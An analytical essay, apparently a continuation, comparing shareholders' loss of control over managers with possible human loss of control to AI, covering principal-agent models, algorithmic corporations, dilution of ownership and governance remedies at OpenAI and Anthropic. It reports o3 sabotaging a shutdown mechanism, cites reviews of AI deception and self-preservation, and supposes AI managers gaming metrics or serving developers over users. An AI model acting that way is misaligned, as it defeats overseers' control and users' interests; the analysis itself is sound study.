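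Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study mostly measured the potential for harm in single conversations, because the researchers usually couldn't see what users did next. It didn't count ordinary deference as a loss, since a person who lets an assistant choose her pension fund may be acting in line with her values. The study is therefore good evidence that some people hand personal decisions to AI and like doing so, but it can't show whether people in general are losing control of companies or governments. Sharma and colleagues describe society-wide loss of control as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured.

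### Managers that people can train and copy

The third premise is that those who run the systems know more and act faster. This may do little harm if they have the right aims. Shareholders have to take human managers largely as they find them, but developers can train an AI system. A commenter on the forum post *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* objects on these grounds to the whole comparison between AI and company staff. Many proposals for aligning AI (getting it to pursue the aims people intend) assume that people can write down its goals mathematically, monitor its internal thoughts or duplicate it, and nobody can do any of this with employees. The commenter adds that it is trivial to build a processor that adds numbers correctly, but much harder to get the right totals from people who care about what the numbers control.

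If AI managers shared the owners' aims and changed course whenever the owners asked, they would be better agents than any board has hired. But developers can't yet train a system precisely enough to guarantee this. They reward good answers, penalise bad ones, and hope that the model learns the right general lesson. Arbel and colleagues compare this to scolding a puppy for urinating in the living room, which may teach it only to use the bedroom instead. They cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. A small change in the wording of its instructions made it resist less, so its behaviour may have been due more to the artificial set-up than to any stable aim.

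Even if training worked perfectly, someone would still have to decide whose aims the AI should share. A supplier might train its system to obey whoever runs the company. The directors would then have a workforce that never leaks, strikes or refuses an order, and shareholders would have less control than before. This kind of alignment would stop AI from taking control, but it could make it easier for a few people to take it.

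Copying may be a greater advantage than training. A board can't watch a candidate for chief executive live through the same year 5,000 times, but it could do this with an AI manager in a simulated company. Suppose the AI would steal in one simulated year out of a thousand. The chance that the board sees at least one theft is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, or about 99 per cent.

A simulated test of an AI is far more informative than a reference from a former employer, but it is useful only if the AI behaves the same way in the job. Looking inside the model might help to check this. Researchers can detect some of what happens there, so Arbel and his colleagues slightly overstate the problem when they say that nobody has much idea what a model's billions of numbers mean. But researchers can't yet read a model's aims as an auditor reads accounts.

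The same weakness affects most of the evidence on whether AI might take control for itself. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, covered enough of it, and would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on whether it would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, they rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the event is.

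Deception had the broadest support, with seven assessments. The evidence leaned slightly against situational awareness, which is roughly an AI's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. This is mildly good news for a board that wants to test an AI manager, because an AI would have to recognise a simulation to behave well only while in one. But the finding depended heavily on how strictly the reviewers scored the studies. The review also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, and newer ones may be quite different.

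Uuk and colleagues deliberately left out what they call passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because they trust AI or face competition, until the decisions become too complex to oversee. This kind most resembles the separation of ownership and control. Berle and Means's managers did not have to deceive anyone or resist dismissal to run their companies, since most shareholders signed the proxy form. A society could lose control in the same way to AI systems that passed all the tests in the review.

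### Would boards, rivals and voters close the gap?

The fourth premise is about the checks on whoever runs the systems. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that operate at superhuman speed and scale. A human reviewer who needs ten minutes for each decision can check 48 in an eight-hour day, which is one in a thousand if an AI system makes 48,000 a day. A random sample of that size could still reveal a common fault, but it would probably miss a single disastrous decision.

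Competition between AI systems might be a stronger check than most boards have over a chief executive. A company that dislikes its AI manager could replace it with a rival's without paying severance or waiting for a new executive to learn the business. If several suppliers offer similar systems, none of them can take much for itself before the customer leaves. This holds as long as the company can tell that something is wrong and hasn't come to depend on one supplier.

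But owners who insist on oversight can also be at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose human review of an AI's decisions costs 3 per cent of sales in an industry where profits would otherwise be 4 per cent of sales. An owner who pays for review gives up three quarters of her profit, and a rival who does without it can cut prices. Each owner might therefore dismiss her reviewers even if she would prefer that every company kept them. This pressure is weaker the more costly mistakes the reviewers catch, and if they save the company more than 3 per cent of sales, keeping them gives it an advantage.

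Boards may become less effective for another reason. Ferreira and Li (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, model a chief executive who looks for deals and sometimes needs the board's help to judge them. Each deal's difficulty and the chief executive's knowledge are random numbers between 0 and 1, and she can judge the deal if her knowledge is at least as great as its difficulty. Without AI, she therefore needs help half the time. Now suppose AI can handle a fraction κ of the deals that defeat her but does not otherwise improve her own skills. She then needs the board with probability

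(1 − κ)/2.

If κ is 0.6, she needs help with 20 per cent of deals instead of 50.

Asking the board for help is risky for a chief executive, because it suggests that she lacks ability and the board may replace her. Asking the AI is private and almost free. The shareholders still want her to consult the board about deals that neither she nor the AI can judge. To encourage this, they choose a friendlier board, which may keep her even when a better replacement is available. As a result, fewer chief executives lose their jobs, and shareholders can pay them less because the job is safer. Giving the board its own AI offsets part of this effect, but reverses it only if AI improves the directors' skills much more than the chief executive's.

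Ferreira and Li present no data on real boards, so their result depends on their model's assumptions. They assume that a person stays in charge and that AI can't do her whole job. The owners in the model are controlling shareholders who design the board themselves, rather than many small shareholders. The model therefore can't show that AI would take control of companies or society. But it shows how AI could weaken a check on a human executive even if the AI has no aims of its own and the owners respond sensibly. A minister who consulted AI instead of her officials might similarly leave fewer people able to question her plans, though the model doesn't cover governments.

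Citizens' main check is the vote. Arbel and his colleagues consider whether AI-run firms would gradually disempower people, and answer that people could still elect governments that ban AI from critical sectors or tie a firm's permitted size to its record. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the vote would remain effective by itself. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits rather than its citizens' labour would have little incentive to ensure that citizens are represented. AI could also give the state much greater influence over what citizens believe.

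The disagreement is partly about whether voting rights can outlast voters' economic importance. Pensioners vote in large numbers and governments respond to them, although most no longer work. But they live among workers who expect to retire, in states that still need those workers. Nobody has yet seen an electorate in which hardly anyone's work was needed, so neither side has a close precedent.

### What principal–agent models leave out

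In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson argued that research on principals and agents counts against some of the more alarming predictions about AI. An agent who knows more than his principal can usually keep something extra for himself, called an agency rent. These rents are generally modest in economists' models, so Hanson saw little reason to think that more capable agents would leave people disastrously worse off. He was responding to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure but not quite what people want, and some come to seek influence for its own sake.

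However, people could lose much of their control even if each AI system took only a modest rent. Each principal could end up richer than before while AI systems as a group gained more influence over the future than people had. The models measure what an agent takes while doing the job, but not what many agents might later do with what they have taken.

The models are also hard to apply to very capable agents, because most models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one he chooses. Suppose an owner rewards an AI manager for reducing customer complaints. In a model where the manager can only improve the service or do nothing, the reward works. But the real system might discover that it can also make the complaints page impossible to find. An economist who thought of this option could add it to the model, but the owner's difficulty is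 that she hasn't thought of it.

Principal-agent models also rarely include a principal who is less intelligent than her agent, and they usually assume that courts can enforce the contract between the two. The assumption about courts may be safe for a while, since people would presumably stop using AI agents that broke their agreements with impunity. It is less safe if people notice the breaches only after they have come to depend on the agents.

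The economic models therefore provide little evidence for or against the claim that very capable AI would cause a catastrophe. The corporate precedent calls for the same caution, because the managers of 1932 knew more than their shareholders about one company but were about as intelligent and no better informed about other subjects. The safest lesson to carry over to AI is that people seldom control an expert whose work they have no time to check. Aghion and Tirole's model implies this even for agents of ordinary ability.

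### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a new legal form, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and any change of ownership would take effect only once it was on a public record.

Each A-corp would have a secure digital certificate. Without it, nothing the company's AI systems did would legally count as the company's act. The owner would give the certificate to an AI manager, which could then grant narrower permissions to other AI systems. One system might be allowed to order up to $5,000 of supplies, for example, but not to borrow money. If an AI system caused harm, investigators could trace the certificate to the company and then to its owners.

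The proposal accepts much of the argument that owners would lose control. It holds that people often couldn't predict or monitor what their AI agents do without so much effort that the agents would no longer be worth using. It would therefore apply the law to the AI systems directly. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, so a fine that takes these away gives it a reason to obey the law, whether or not it has any feelings about being fined. AI managers would also have a reason to supervise the systems below them, because a careless system could lose the company's assets. A-corps that supervised badly would tend to run out of money and disappear.

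Arbel and his colleagues expect that, in the long run, an A-corp's goals will match those of its high-level AI managers. This is very close to what Berle and Means called management control, except that the managers are not human. Owners would still have one strong power, because an owner who disliked how the AI used the company's assets could take them all as dividends and wind the company up. Arbel and his colleagues add that if the company was doing well, she might prefer to let the AI systems use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary.

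A sole owner could credibly make that threat. A million small shareholders would first have to agree, and closing a profitable company just to change one of its decisions would be expensive. The A-corp would therefore make it easier to find out who owns an AI-run firm, but would do little to help scattered owners direct it.

Argentina's government has already proposed something similar. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents, which President Javier Milei defended in the Financial Times. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, Arbel and his co-authors reply that AI agents are entering these systems anyway, and that registration and certificates the state can revoke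 would restrain them. They criticise the bill for having neither. It would make a company pay for harm its agents cause and put "Automatizada" in its name, but victims would have no registry to find out which company's agents were responsible.

Giving this power to the state would be better than relying on shareholders, because a regulator could revoke a dangerous company's certificate without waiting for its owners to organise. But if the regulator used AI to decide which certificates to revoke, and its officials approved nearly all the recommendations without reading them, citizens would have the same problem with their government that shareholders had with the company.

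## If people kept ownership and lost control, would they still benefit?

Shareholders with almost no control over their companies have often earned good returns, and studies have found no clear evidence that management control made owners poorer. People who own AI-run firms might likewise live comfortably on the dividends without running them.

### Roger's objection and Douglas's reply

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger argued this point when Kulveit and colleagues posted their paper on LessWrong, a discussion forum. He expected that AI systems would not lie egregiously or gain strong legal rights, and that the world would avoid a major war. He thought owners of capital would then know the consequences of how they used it, which would make gradual disempowerment less likely.

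Raymond Douglas, one of the paper's authors, replied that owners often don't know this even now. He said he had very little sense of what his own stocks were doing, and he suspected that many chief executives didn't understand most of what went on in their companies. He was unsure whether AI would make oversight easier or harder, but he expected much of the economic harm to come from competition. A chief executive who finds a department doing damage can close it, but if every rival does the same damage to stay in business, closing one department hardly reduces the total.

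Roger answered that there was still no massive gap between shareholders' interests and what companies do. He expected AI-run companies to return most of their surplus to their shareholders, who could then spend it on art or on filling the world with happy lizards. He asked for a simple story, plausible at every step, in which power ends up with AI systems instead of shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

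Roger seems to have the stronger argument about income, and Douglas about control. Shareholders could lose influence through poor oversight and competition, but neither would necessarily stop their dividends. Suppose two AI-run firms start at the same size and each earn 20 per cent a year on their capital. One reinvests everything and grows by 20 per cent a year. The other pays a tenth of its profit to its owners and grows by 18 per cent. After 20 years the second firm is 29 per cent smaller than the first, and after a century it is less than a fifth of the size. But it has still grown 27-fold in the first 20 years and paid its owners every year. They have reason to worry about their income only if the larger firm can use its size to take something the smaller one needs.

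### What did the good returns depend on?

Shareholders got their money partly because courts stopped managers from taking it. Courts might survive in an economy run by AI, because firms would still want someone to enforce their contracts with one another. But a state can enforce those contracts while doing little to protect small shareholders, as Texas did when it let companies block small shareholders' derivative suits. If AI also did most of the work of judges and prosecutors, shareholders' protection would depend on whoever instructed those systems, or on the systems themselves.

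Managers have also been humans subject to the same law as everyone else. A chief executive who steals from shareholders may go to prison. He probably has a house and a pension, so he wants courts to protect property in general, and he would suffer if the economy collapsed. An AI manager has no such stake in society unless somebody gives it one. Fines might give it a reason to obey the law, as Arbel and his colleagues hope, but only while people or well-behaved AI systems control the state that collects the fines.

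A shareholder can protect herself from one bad company by selling her shares, if there is a better company to buy. Selling would protect her less if a few AI models ran most companies, since a fault in one model could affect thousands of firms on the same day. She could still sell, but the price would already have fallen because other investors would know about the fault too.

Companies that expect to need more money from investors have a reason to treat existing ones well. That reason could last for a long time, because data centres are expensive. But a firm that earns 30 per cent a year on its capital and keeps all its profits doubles its capital in under three years without outside money. As AI-run firms become more profitable, they may have less need for new shareholders and so less reason to treat existing ones well.

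### When a rising share price hurts the shareholder

Even a company that reliably raises its share price may make its shareholders worse off. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, gives several ways this can happen. The company may poison a shareholder or the society she lives in. It may make its customers, including her, dependent on it and then exploit them. It may also destroy a rival in which she owns shares.

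Suppose a woman owns $10,000 of shares in a chemical company worth $10 billion. The company saves money by dumping waste in a river, which raises its value by $50 million, or 0.5 per cent, so her shares gain $50. But she lives downstream in a town of 100,000 people, and the pollution costs each of them $2,000 in medical bills and lower house prices. She is $1,950 worse off, and the town as a whole loses $200 million, four times what the company gains. Selling her shares wouldn't help, because she would still live by the river. A resident would need more than $400,000 of the company's shares to come out ahead.

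Shareholders can lose in a similar way when their company ruins a rival they also own shares in. If the company gains $100 million by destroying a competitor worth $300 million, someone who owns a millionth of each gains $100 and loses $300. Yet the managers would have raised their own company's share price, as pay, debt and takeovers encouraged them to do. An AI manager that pursued the same target more skilfully might find many more such opportunities.

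Drexler warns that equating share value with benefit to shareholders encourages complacency about whether companies serve human interests. The economists Hart and Zingales (2017) make a related argument in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. They consider shareholders who care about the harm a company does to others, where that harm can't be fully separated from how the company makes its products. If the shareholders of the chemical company could clean the river for $10 million, they might let it dump the waste, take the $50 million and pay for the cleaning. If cleaning the river would cost $300 million, they might prefer that the company had never polluted it.

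Hart and Zingales suggest letting shareholders vote on company policy as one way to find out what they prefer. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, notes that some shareholders already press companies to take environmental and social actions that may reduce market value. Shareholders who have lost control can't influence companies this way and would have to rely on the government to ban practices such as dumping, as shareholders mostly do now. The good returns of the past century are therefore a slightly misleading precedent, because they came from companies that voters could restrain in other ways.

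### Could people lose the ownership too?

Roger's objection assumes that people go on owning most of the economy. The history of Europe's landed aristocracy gives some reason to doubt this. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital and dominated politics. Industrialists overtook them within a century or two, even though factories, canals and railways needed huge investments that landowners seemed well placed to make. In an interview with Wilbin, David Duvenaud, another of the paper's authors, similarly asks how kings, who once owned everything, became figureheads who captured only a small part of the surplus.

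Violence explains some of this. The French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI, and in many countries revolutions and land reforms took the nobility's property. The heirs of aristocrats who avoided these upheavals are often still rich, so Roger could cite them as evidence for his side. But an owning class might also lose its position peacefully, for four economic reasons that could all apply to people in an economy run by AI.

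People who kept ownership could still lose out because the most valuable kind of capital changes. Land was the most important productive asset in 1750, but by 1850 a landowner also needed to own factories and railways to keep his position. The most valuable assets of an AI economy might be computing power, AI systems or something nobody has invented yet. People who own houses and shares in today's companies would have to exchange them for the new assets before those became expensive.

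Investors could try to avoid this problem by owning a little of everything, but index funds mostly buy companies that are already large. Suppose a start-up worth $1 million grows to $100 billion before it joins an index, and then doubles. Index investors share in the doubling but miss the earlier 100,000-fold growth. Private investment funds buy into some companies earlier, but nobody can invest in every company, and one that funds its growth from its own profits may have no shares for sale.

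Owners also can't charge every user exactly what their capital is worth to that user. A landlord who knows how much wheat a field yields can set a rent that takes nearly everything the tenant doesn't need to live on, say £100 a year. Suppose a manufacturer wants to put a factory on the field and would earn £1,000 a year from it. The landlord doesn't know this, and his neighbours are offering similar fields for £120, so he lets the field for £120. The manufacturer keeps £880 and may soon be able to buy a field of his own. An AI system that rented computing power and kept what it earned could build up capital in the same way. To prevent this entirely, human owners would have to act together as a monopoly and know what each AI system could afford to pay.

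Finally, growth compounds even a small loss of this kind. Suppose people own everything at the start, and in each round of growth new owners gain 1 per cent of the total. Everyone who already owns something, including the new owners from earlier rounds, is left with 99 per cent of their previous share. After 100 rounds the original owners hold

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or about 37 per cent.

The original owners' share falls below half after 69 rounds. A hundred rounds take a century if each lasts a year, but just over eight years if each lasts a month. If the new owners gained 10 per cent each time, the original owners would lose their majority after seven rounds.

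### How likely is that much dilution?

This calculation assumes that the loss continues at the same rate for all 100 rounds, that the original owners never buy into the newcomers' businesses, and that both groups save equally. It describes a human loss only if the new owners are AI systems or organisations that no person controls. The industrialists who overtook the aristocracy were people, so humanity as a whole lost nothing.

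A smaller share can also be worth much more. If the economy grows by 5 per cent in each round, it is about 131 times as large after 100 rounds, and the original owners' 37 per cent makes them 48 times as rich as when they owned everything. They gain overall as long as growth is at least slightly above 1 per cent a round, unless the newcomers bid up the price of a necessity such as land or energy. Dilution would therefore threaten people's control long before their income.

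Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an essay that predicts no dilution. The essay argues that once everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone will earn the same return and so keep the same share of total wealth. The two predictions differ mainly over whether investors can buy new assets as soon as they become valuable. An AI adviser could spread a saver's money over thousands of start-ups that want it, which would weaken the argument about index funds, but it couldn't help with businesses that never sell shares.

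Governments could also tax the newcomers. According to Astral Codex Ten, some kind of government intervention is pretty likely, because voters who accept large fortunes for the sake of growth may be less generous when the rich are immortal and don't work. A tax could also work against AI owners. If the state took 1 per cent of the newcomers' holdings in each round and gave it to the original owners, the original owners' share would level off at about half instead of shrinking towards zero. This would require a government that still sided with its citizens, so people would need to keep political control after losing control of the economy.

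The simplest reply is that AI systems can't own property under existing law. Everything an AI-run firm earns belongs to the firm, and people own its shares, so none of it can go to the AI. Roger relied on this when he assumed that AI systems would not gain strong rights. Douglas agreed about the law, but he expected competition to push people into giving AI systems the power to decide in practice. He thought the condition about AI rights would be the first of Roger's three to fail.

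Suppose an AI manager reinvests every dollar for fifty years and nobody can make it stop. The shareholders would still legally own the company, and by the dilution calculation they would have lost nothing. But they would receive no income, and their shares would be worth only what buyers would pay in the hope of a dividend. Their income therefore depends less on whether AI systems can legally own things than on whether shareholders can force a company to pay them or close it down.

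### Is income without control enough?

People could have both income and control, income without control, or neither. A founder who holds most of his company's votes has both. Most of AT&T's shareholders in 1929 had income without control, and so would people who lived on dividends from an economy that AI systems directed. Someone who lost her job to AI, owned nothing and lived under a government that no longer needed her might have neither.

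All three could exist at once. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the paper gives little reason to think everyone would lose power if AI systems did what their controllers wanted. It argues that the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and the most powerful countries would probably not compete until they had lost all power themselves, because truthful and extremely capable AI assistants would warn them of a catastrophe. This is a good argument that some people would stay in charge, but that small group could decide how much income everyone else received.

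People who agree about all these facts may still disagree about whether income without control is a bad outcome. Suppose people would receive $200,000 a year and excellent medical care in an economy run by AI, but only $50,000 a year in one they ran themselves. Someone who values only welfare (health, comfort and happiness) would prefer the first. She would still want some control as insurance against losing the payments. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that they would stop for good, the chance that they were still arriving after a century would again be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

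Someone who values self-direction thinks it matters that people make their own decisions, even when someone else would make better ones. Few people object when a guardian runs a child's business, as in Means's example. If he were still running it when she was forty and refused to listen to her, most people would think he had wronged her, even if he had made her rich. On this view, if humanity received generous dividends but could not change the direction of its own society, it would be in the same position as the forty-year-old.

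But self-direction covers both running one's own life and helping to run a society. A rich person with no say over the economy could still choose where to live, whom to marry and what to study, perhaps more freely than most people can now. The essay that Astral Codex Ten discusses describes such a future as a richer and more unequal Norway, where people without much capital could affect hardly anything beyond their social circle. Most people already have little influence on the wider world, so a typical person might notice little difference. But she would lose the chance to join with millions of others to change something important, as people have occasionally done through elections, strikes and revolutions.

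In a comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett suggests that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. Economic growth reduced the aristocracy's relative power, and few people now regret that. But this was good largely because peasants and workers gained from it, and their lives mattered as much as the aristocrats' did. The comparison works only if the interests of AI systems also count. If AI systems have no experiences, people would be giving up power to something that gets no benefit from having it. The aristocrats also kept the vote and lived among people with much the same needs, which would not be true of humans among AI systems.

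### People who own no shares

Roger limited his objection to people with capital. He thought something else would have to go wrong for everyone to lose out, but allowed that people without much capital might lose out anyway. Most of them can now earn money by working. If AI replaced their work, they would depend on taxes, charity or their families, and the good returns AT&T's shareholders earned would be no precedent for them.

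It might cost very little to support them. If AI made the economy 100 times as large, 1 per cent of output would equal everything the world produces today. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which everyone receives $50,000 a year and investments grow 1,000-fold in the first year. Someone who invested half of the first payment would have $25 million after one year. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but they show how much could depend on that payment, since people with nothing to invest would gain nothing from the growth.

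People who own no shares and live in countries without large AI companies would have the weakest claim to that payment. Their governments would have little AI profit to tax, and the governments that could tax it would answer, at best, to other voters. An American programme would probably pay Americans first. Someone in Malawi might breathe air that an AI-run firm had polluted without owning shares in the firm or having a vote in the country that could stop it.

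## Which corporate remedies could keep AI under human control?

The remedies that protected shareholders worked because they gave someone in particular both the right and a reason to act. An investor could sue over false accounts, a bidder could make money by replacing a bad board, and a fund could cast millions of votes at once. Each remedy has a counterpart for AI systems and the companies that develop them, but it may fail without the conditions that the original depended on.

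| Remedy | Counterpart for AI | What made it work in companies | Does that hold for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Logs, incident reports, outside audits | Common accounting rules, and investors who could sell or sue | Partly: there are plenty of records, but few agreed standards |
| Duty of loyalty | A rule that an agent must put its user first | A known beneficiary, and a defendant with money | Only if a person or company answers for the agent |
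| Independent board | Directors or trustees with a duty to a mission | Enough knowledge, and secure seats | Doubtful, on OpenAI's experience |
| Incentives | Rewards for AI systems, or liability for developers | Managers who wanted money and feared losing it | For developers, yes; for AI systems, perhaps not |
| Dismissal | Replacing an AI system, or its developer's managers | A business that could survive the change | Less so as people come to depend on one system |
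| Pooled votes | Funds, assemblies or AI delegates | Votes to pool, and aims that most savers shared | For shareholders, yes; users have no votes |

### Records that somebody has to read

In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt doubts that the usual remedies will work well on AI agents but is fairly hopeful about records. An agent can log everything it does, developers can read the intermediate steps of its reasoning, and researchers can run experiments on it that they couldn't run on an employee. A carmaker's board has no transcript of the conversations in which its executives decided to close a factory, but it could have one if AI agents had done the work.

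Reading an agent's transcript is harder. Kolt notes that an agent may produce thousands of words for each action, and that its stated reasoning may not match what determines its behaviour. If an agent writes 2,000 words for each of 500 actions a day, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 67 hours to read one day's transcript. Other AI systems could read it instead, though they may have faults of their own. Kolt also warns that people may rely more on agents monitored by AI, which would make a monitoring failure more damaging.

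Outsiders see much less of an AI system than its developer does. Kolt supports proposals for identifiers that show when an AI agent has taken part in a transaction, for logs and real-time tracking, and for giving auditors access to a model's code and training data. These measures would make problems harder to hide, but he points out that monitoring only identifies problems, and somebody else has to penalise or prevent them.

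Financial disclosure helped investors partly because companies drew up their accounts by similar rules. No comparable set of rules defines a safe AI model, so two honest auditors could test the same model and reach different conclusions. Auditors also need to be independent of the company they audit. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for the company, so it had a lot to lose by objecting to the accounts. An AI auditor whom the developer chooses and pays would have a similar conflict of interest.

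### Whom should an agent be loyal to?

The duty of loyalty in American agency law forbids an agent to profit secretly from the principal's business, help the other side in a deal, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or secrets for anyone else. Kolt thinks there is only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue interests of their own. But profit-seeking companies build the most advanced agents, and an agent might serve its developer at the user's expense.

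Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel. Two rooms at different hotels are equally good, but one costs $200 and the other costs $220, and the hotel with the $220 room pays the agent's developer a 10 per cent commission. If the agent books that room, the user loses $20 and the developer gains $22. The user probably won't notice, because she asked the agent to book so that she wouldn't have to compare hotels herself.

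Under a duty to disclose conflicts of interest, the user would learn about the commission. Kolt also discusses a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to explain how its choice served the user. This resembles the rule that a controlling shareholder who sells property to his own company has to prove the deal was fair. The rule works in companies because other shareholders can sue the controller, who has money to pay them. An AI agent has no money, so the duty would have to fall on the developer or whoever else operates the agent. Users would rarely sue over $20, so a regulator or a lawyer acting for many users at once would have to enforce the duty.

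Kolt's principle of inclusivity would have AI agents promote a wider range of interests and values than those of their users alone. An agent that runs an online shop and is loyal only to its user might charge some customers unfairly high prices or buy goods whose production does serious environmental damage.

This is close to Merrick Dodd's view that managers should consider employees and customers as well as shareholders, and Berle's reply to Dodd also applies. An agent allowed to serve its user, its developer or the public can defend almost any decision as good for one of them. Kolt leaves open whose interests should count and how to weigh them. Agency law offers some help, since a trustee with several beneficiaries may have to treat them impartially. An agent may also act for principals with conflicting interests if they all consent, but an agent with millions of users could never ask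 them all. It may be better to make the agent loyal to its user within limits that the law sets for everyone, which is roughly what the law expects of an accountant. Legislators would then represent the public when they wrote the limits, and nobody would have to trust the agent to balance society's interests correctly.

### Rewards and penalties

Kolt gives three reasons why incentives may work badly on AI agents. Money may not motivate an agent, so a bonus or a fine may not change its behavior. Many failures also come from incompetence rather than bad motives. A customer-service agent that misstates the refund policy because a case is unfamiliar won't do better if offered a share of the profits. Developers could train an agent to value its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to solve.

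Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reach nearly the opposite conclusion in their proposal for algorithmic corporations, because they expect an AI to need money and computing power for almost any goal. They may have a different kind of agent in mind. Fines are useless against the customer-service agent that makes an honest mistake, but they might restrain a much more capable system that makes long-term plans. Neither system would learn from a fine what its owners want.

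Kolt would rather give people the incentives, by making them liable for the harm their AI agents cause. Ordinary agency law is a poor model for this because it tends to hold a principal liable only if the principal controls how the agent works. Under that rule, a company could avoid liability by not supervising its AI agents. Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the money to put it right.

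Suppose a shop uses an AI agent that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $10 million of damage, an expected $100,000 a year. For $30,000, the developer could run a test that would halve the risk. If the developer had to pay for the damage, it would run the test, because that would prevent an average of $50,000 of damage a year. But if only the shop were liable, and it had assets of $50,000, the developer would have no financial reason to run the test. The shop couldn't run the test itself, because it has no access to the model's internals.

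Liability has limits even when it falls on the right company. Courts usually hold people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and Kolt doubts that this rule suits agents whose behaviour is unpredictable. He also worries that if specialised AI agents had to meet the higher standard the law sets for experts, OpenAI and Google might stop building them and leave poorer companies to build less safe ones. A company also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

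### A board that could dismiss but not replace

Employers can dismiss a bad employee, but Kolt points out that shutting down an AI agent may be costly or impractical if important work depends on it. People can also become too important to dismiss, as when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and he was reinstated within days.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations. When it needed more money, it created subsidiaries that could sell shares to investors and give them to employees, but the nonprofit's board kept control of them all. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", and investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times what they put in. For Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, a 100-fold cap would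 have been $1.3 trillion.

OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the aim was to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission of ensuring that very advanced AI benefits all of humanity. Employees threatened to leave en masse for jobs at Microsoft. Within days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left the board.

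OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman in 2023, and no shareholder could outvote it. When Rockefeller removed Colonel Stewart from Standard Oil of Indiana in 1929, the company kept its refineries, but OpenAI's most valuable assets were people who could leave within a week, along with computing power that Microsoft supplied.

The Harvard chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers with large stakes in a company's future profits. An employee with $10 million of shares loses $1 million if a delay for safety testing cuts the company's value by 10 per cent. Giving managers shares was supposed to make them care about shareholders' returns. At a company meant to put safety before profit, the same remedy gives hundreds of employees a reason to resist the board.

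But money may not have been the main reason for the revolt. The board had said only that Altman was not consistently candid with it, and even employees without shares might have backed a popular chief executive against directors who would not explain their decision. Superstakeholders could also use their power for safety, since researchers who threatened to leave over a reckless release would be just as hard to replace. The crisis shows that a legal right to dismiss an executive is not enough when the staff can follow that executive out, but it is weaker evidence that employees with shares will always choose profit.

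### What OpenAI and Anthropic have built since

Hart and Zingales coined the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to give up their social aims over time. Small shareholders may sell to a bidder whose plans they dislike, as in the factory takeover example, so directors who want to keep their jobs may adopt those plans first. They suggested that a founder could prevent this by moving power from shareholders to the board. The Harvard chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did this but left themselves open to pressure from their superstakeholders, so both will probably drift towards profit anyway.

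OpenAI reorganised itself in October 2025 and removed its old caps on profits. According to its announcement, *Built to Benefit Everyone*, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of a new public benefit corporation. Microsoft received about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors received the rest. A public benefit corporation is a business whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects.

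The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of OpenAI's directors and can remove them, although others own nearly three quarters of the company's shares. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the company's restructuring if it met several conditions. These require directors to put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns when they decide on safety and security, and let a committee of the Foundation stop the release of a model.

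These terms improve on the 2023 structure by giving an outside official specific obligations to enforce. An attorney general could also have sued under that structure, but would have had to argue about a very general charitable purpose. The terms do less to address the cause of the board's defeat, because employees can still leave and their shares are no longer capped.

Anthropic, a rival developer, is also a public benefit corporation, and it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect three of its five directors once it has raised enough money. According to a calculation in the Harvard chapter, they would gain this right by 2025 at the latest. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. If they thought the company was becoming reckless, they could elect a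 new board majority, which could then dismiss the chief executive.

It is less clear who would act if the trustees did nothing. The company can sue them, and so can shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. But as the Harvard chapter notes, shareholders might sue a trustee who harms the company, but presumably not one who allows a dangerous and profitable product. According to Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust, a large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This protects investors against foolish trustees, but it also lets enough investors acting together remove the check on themselves.

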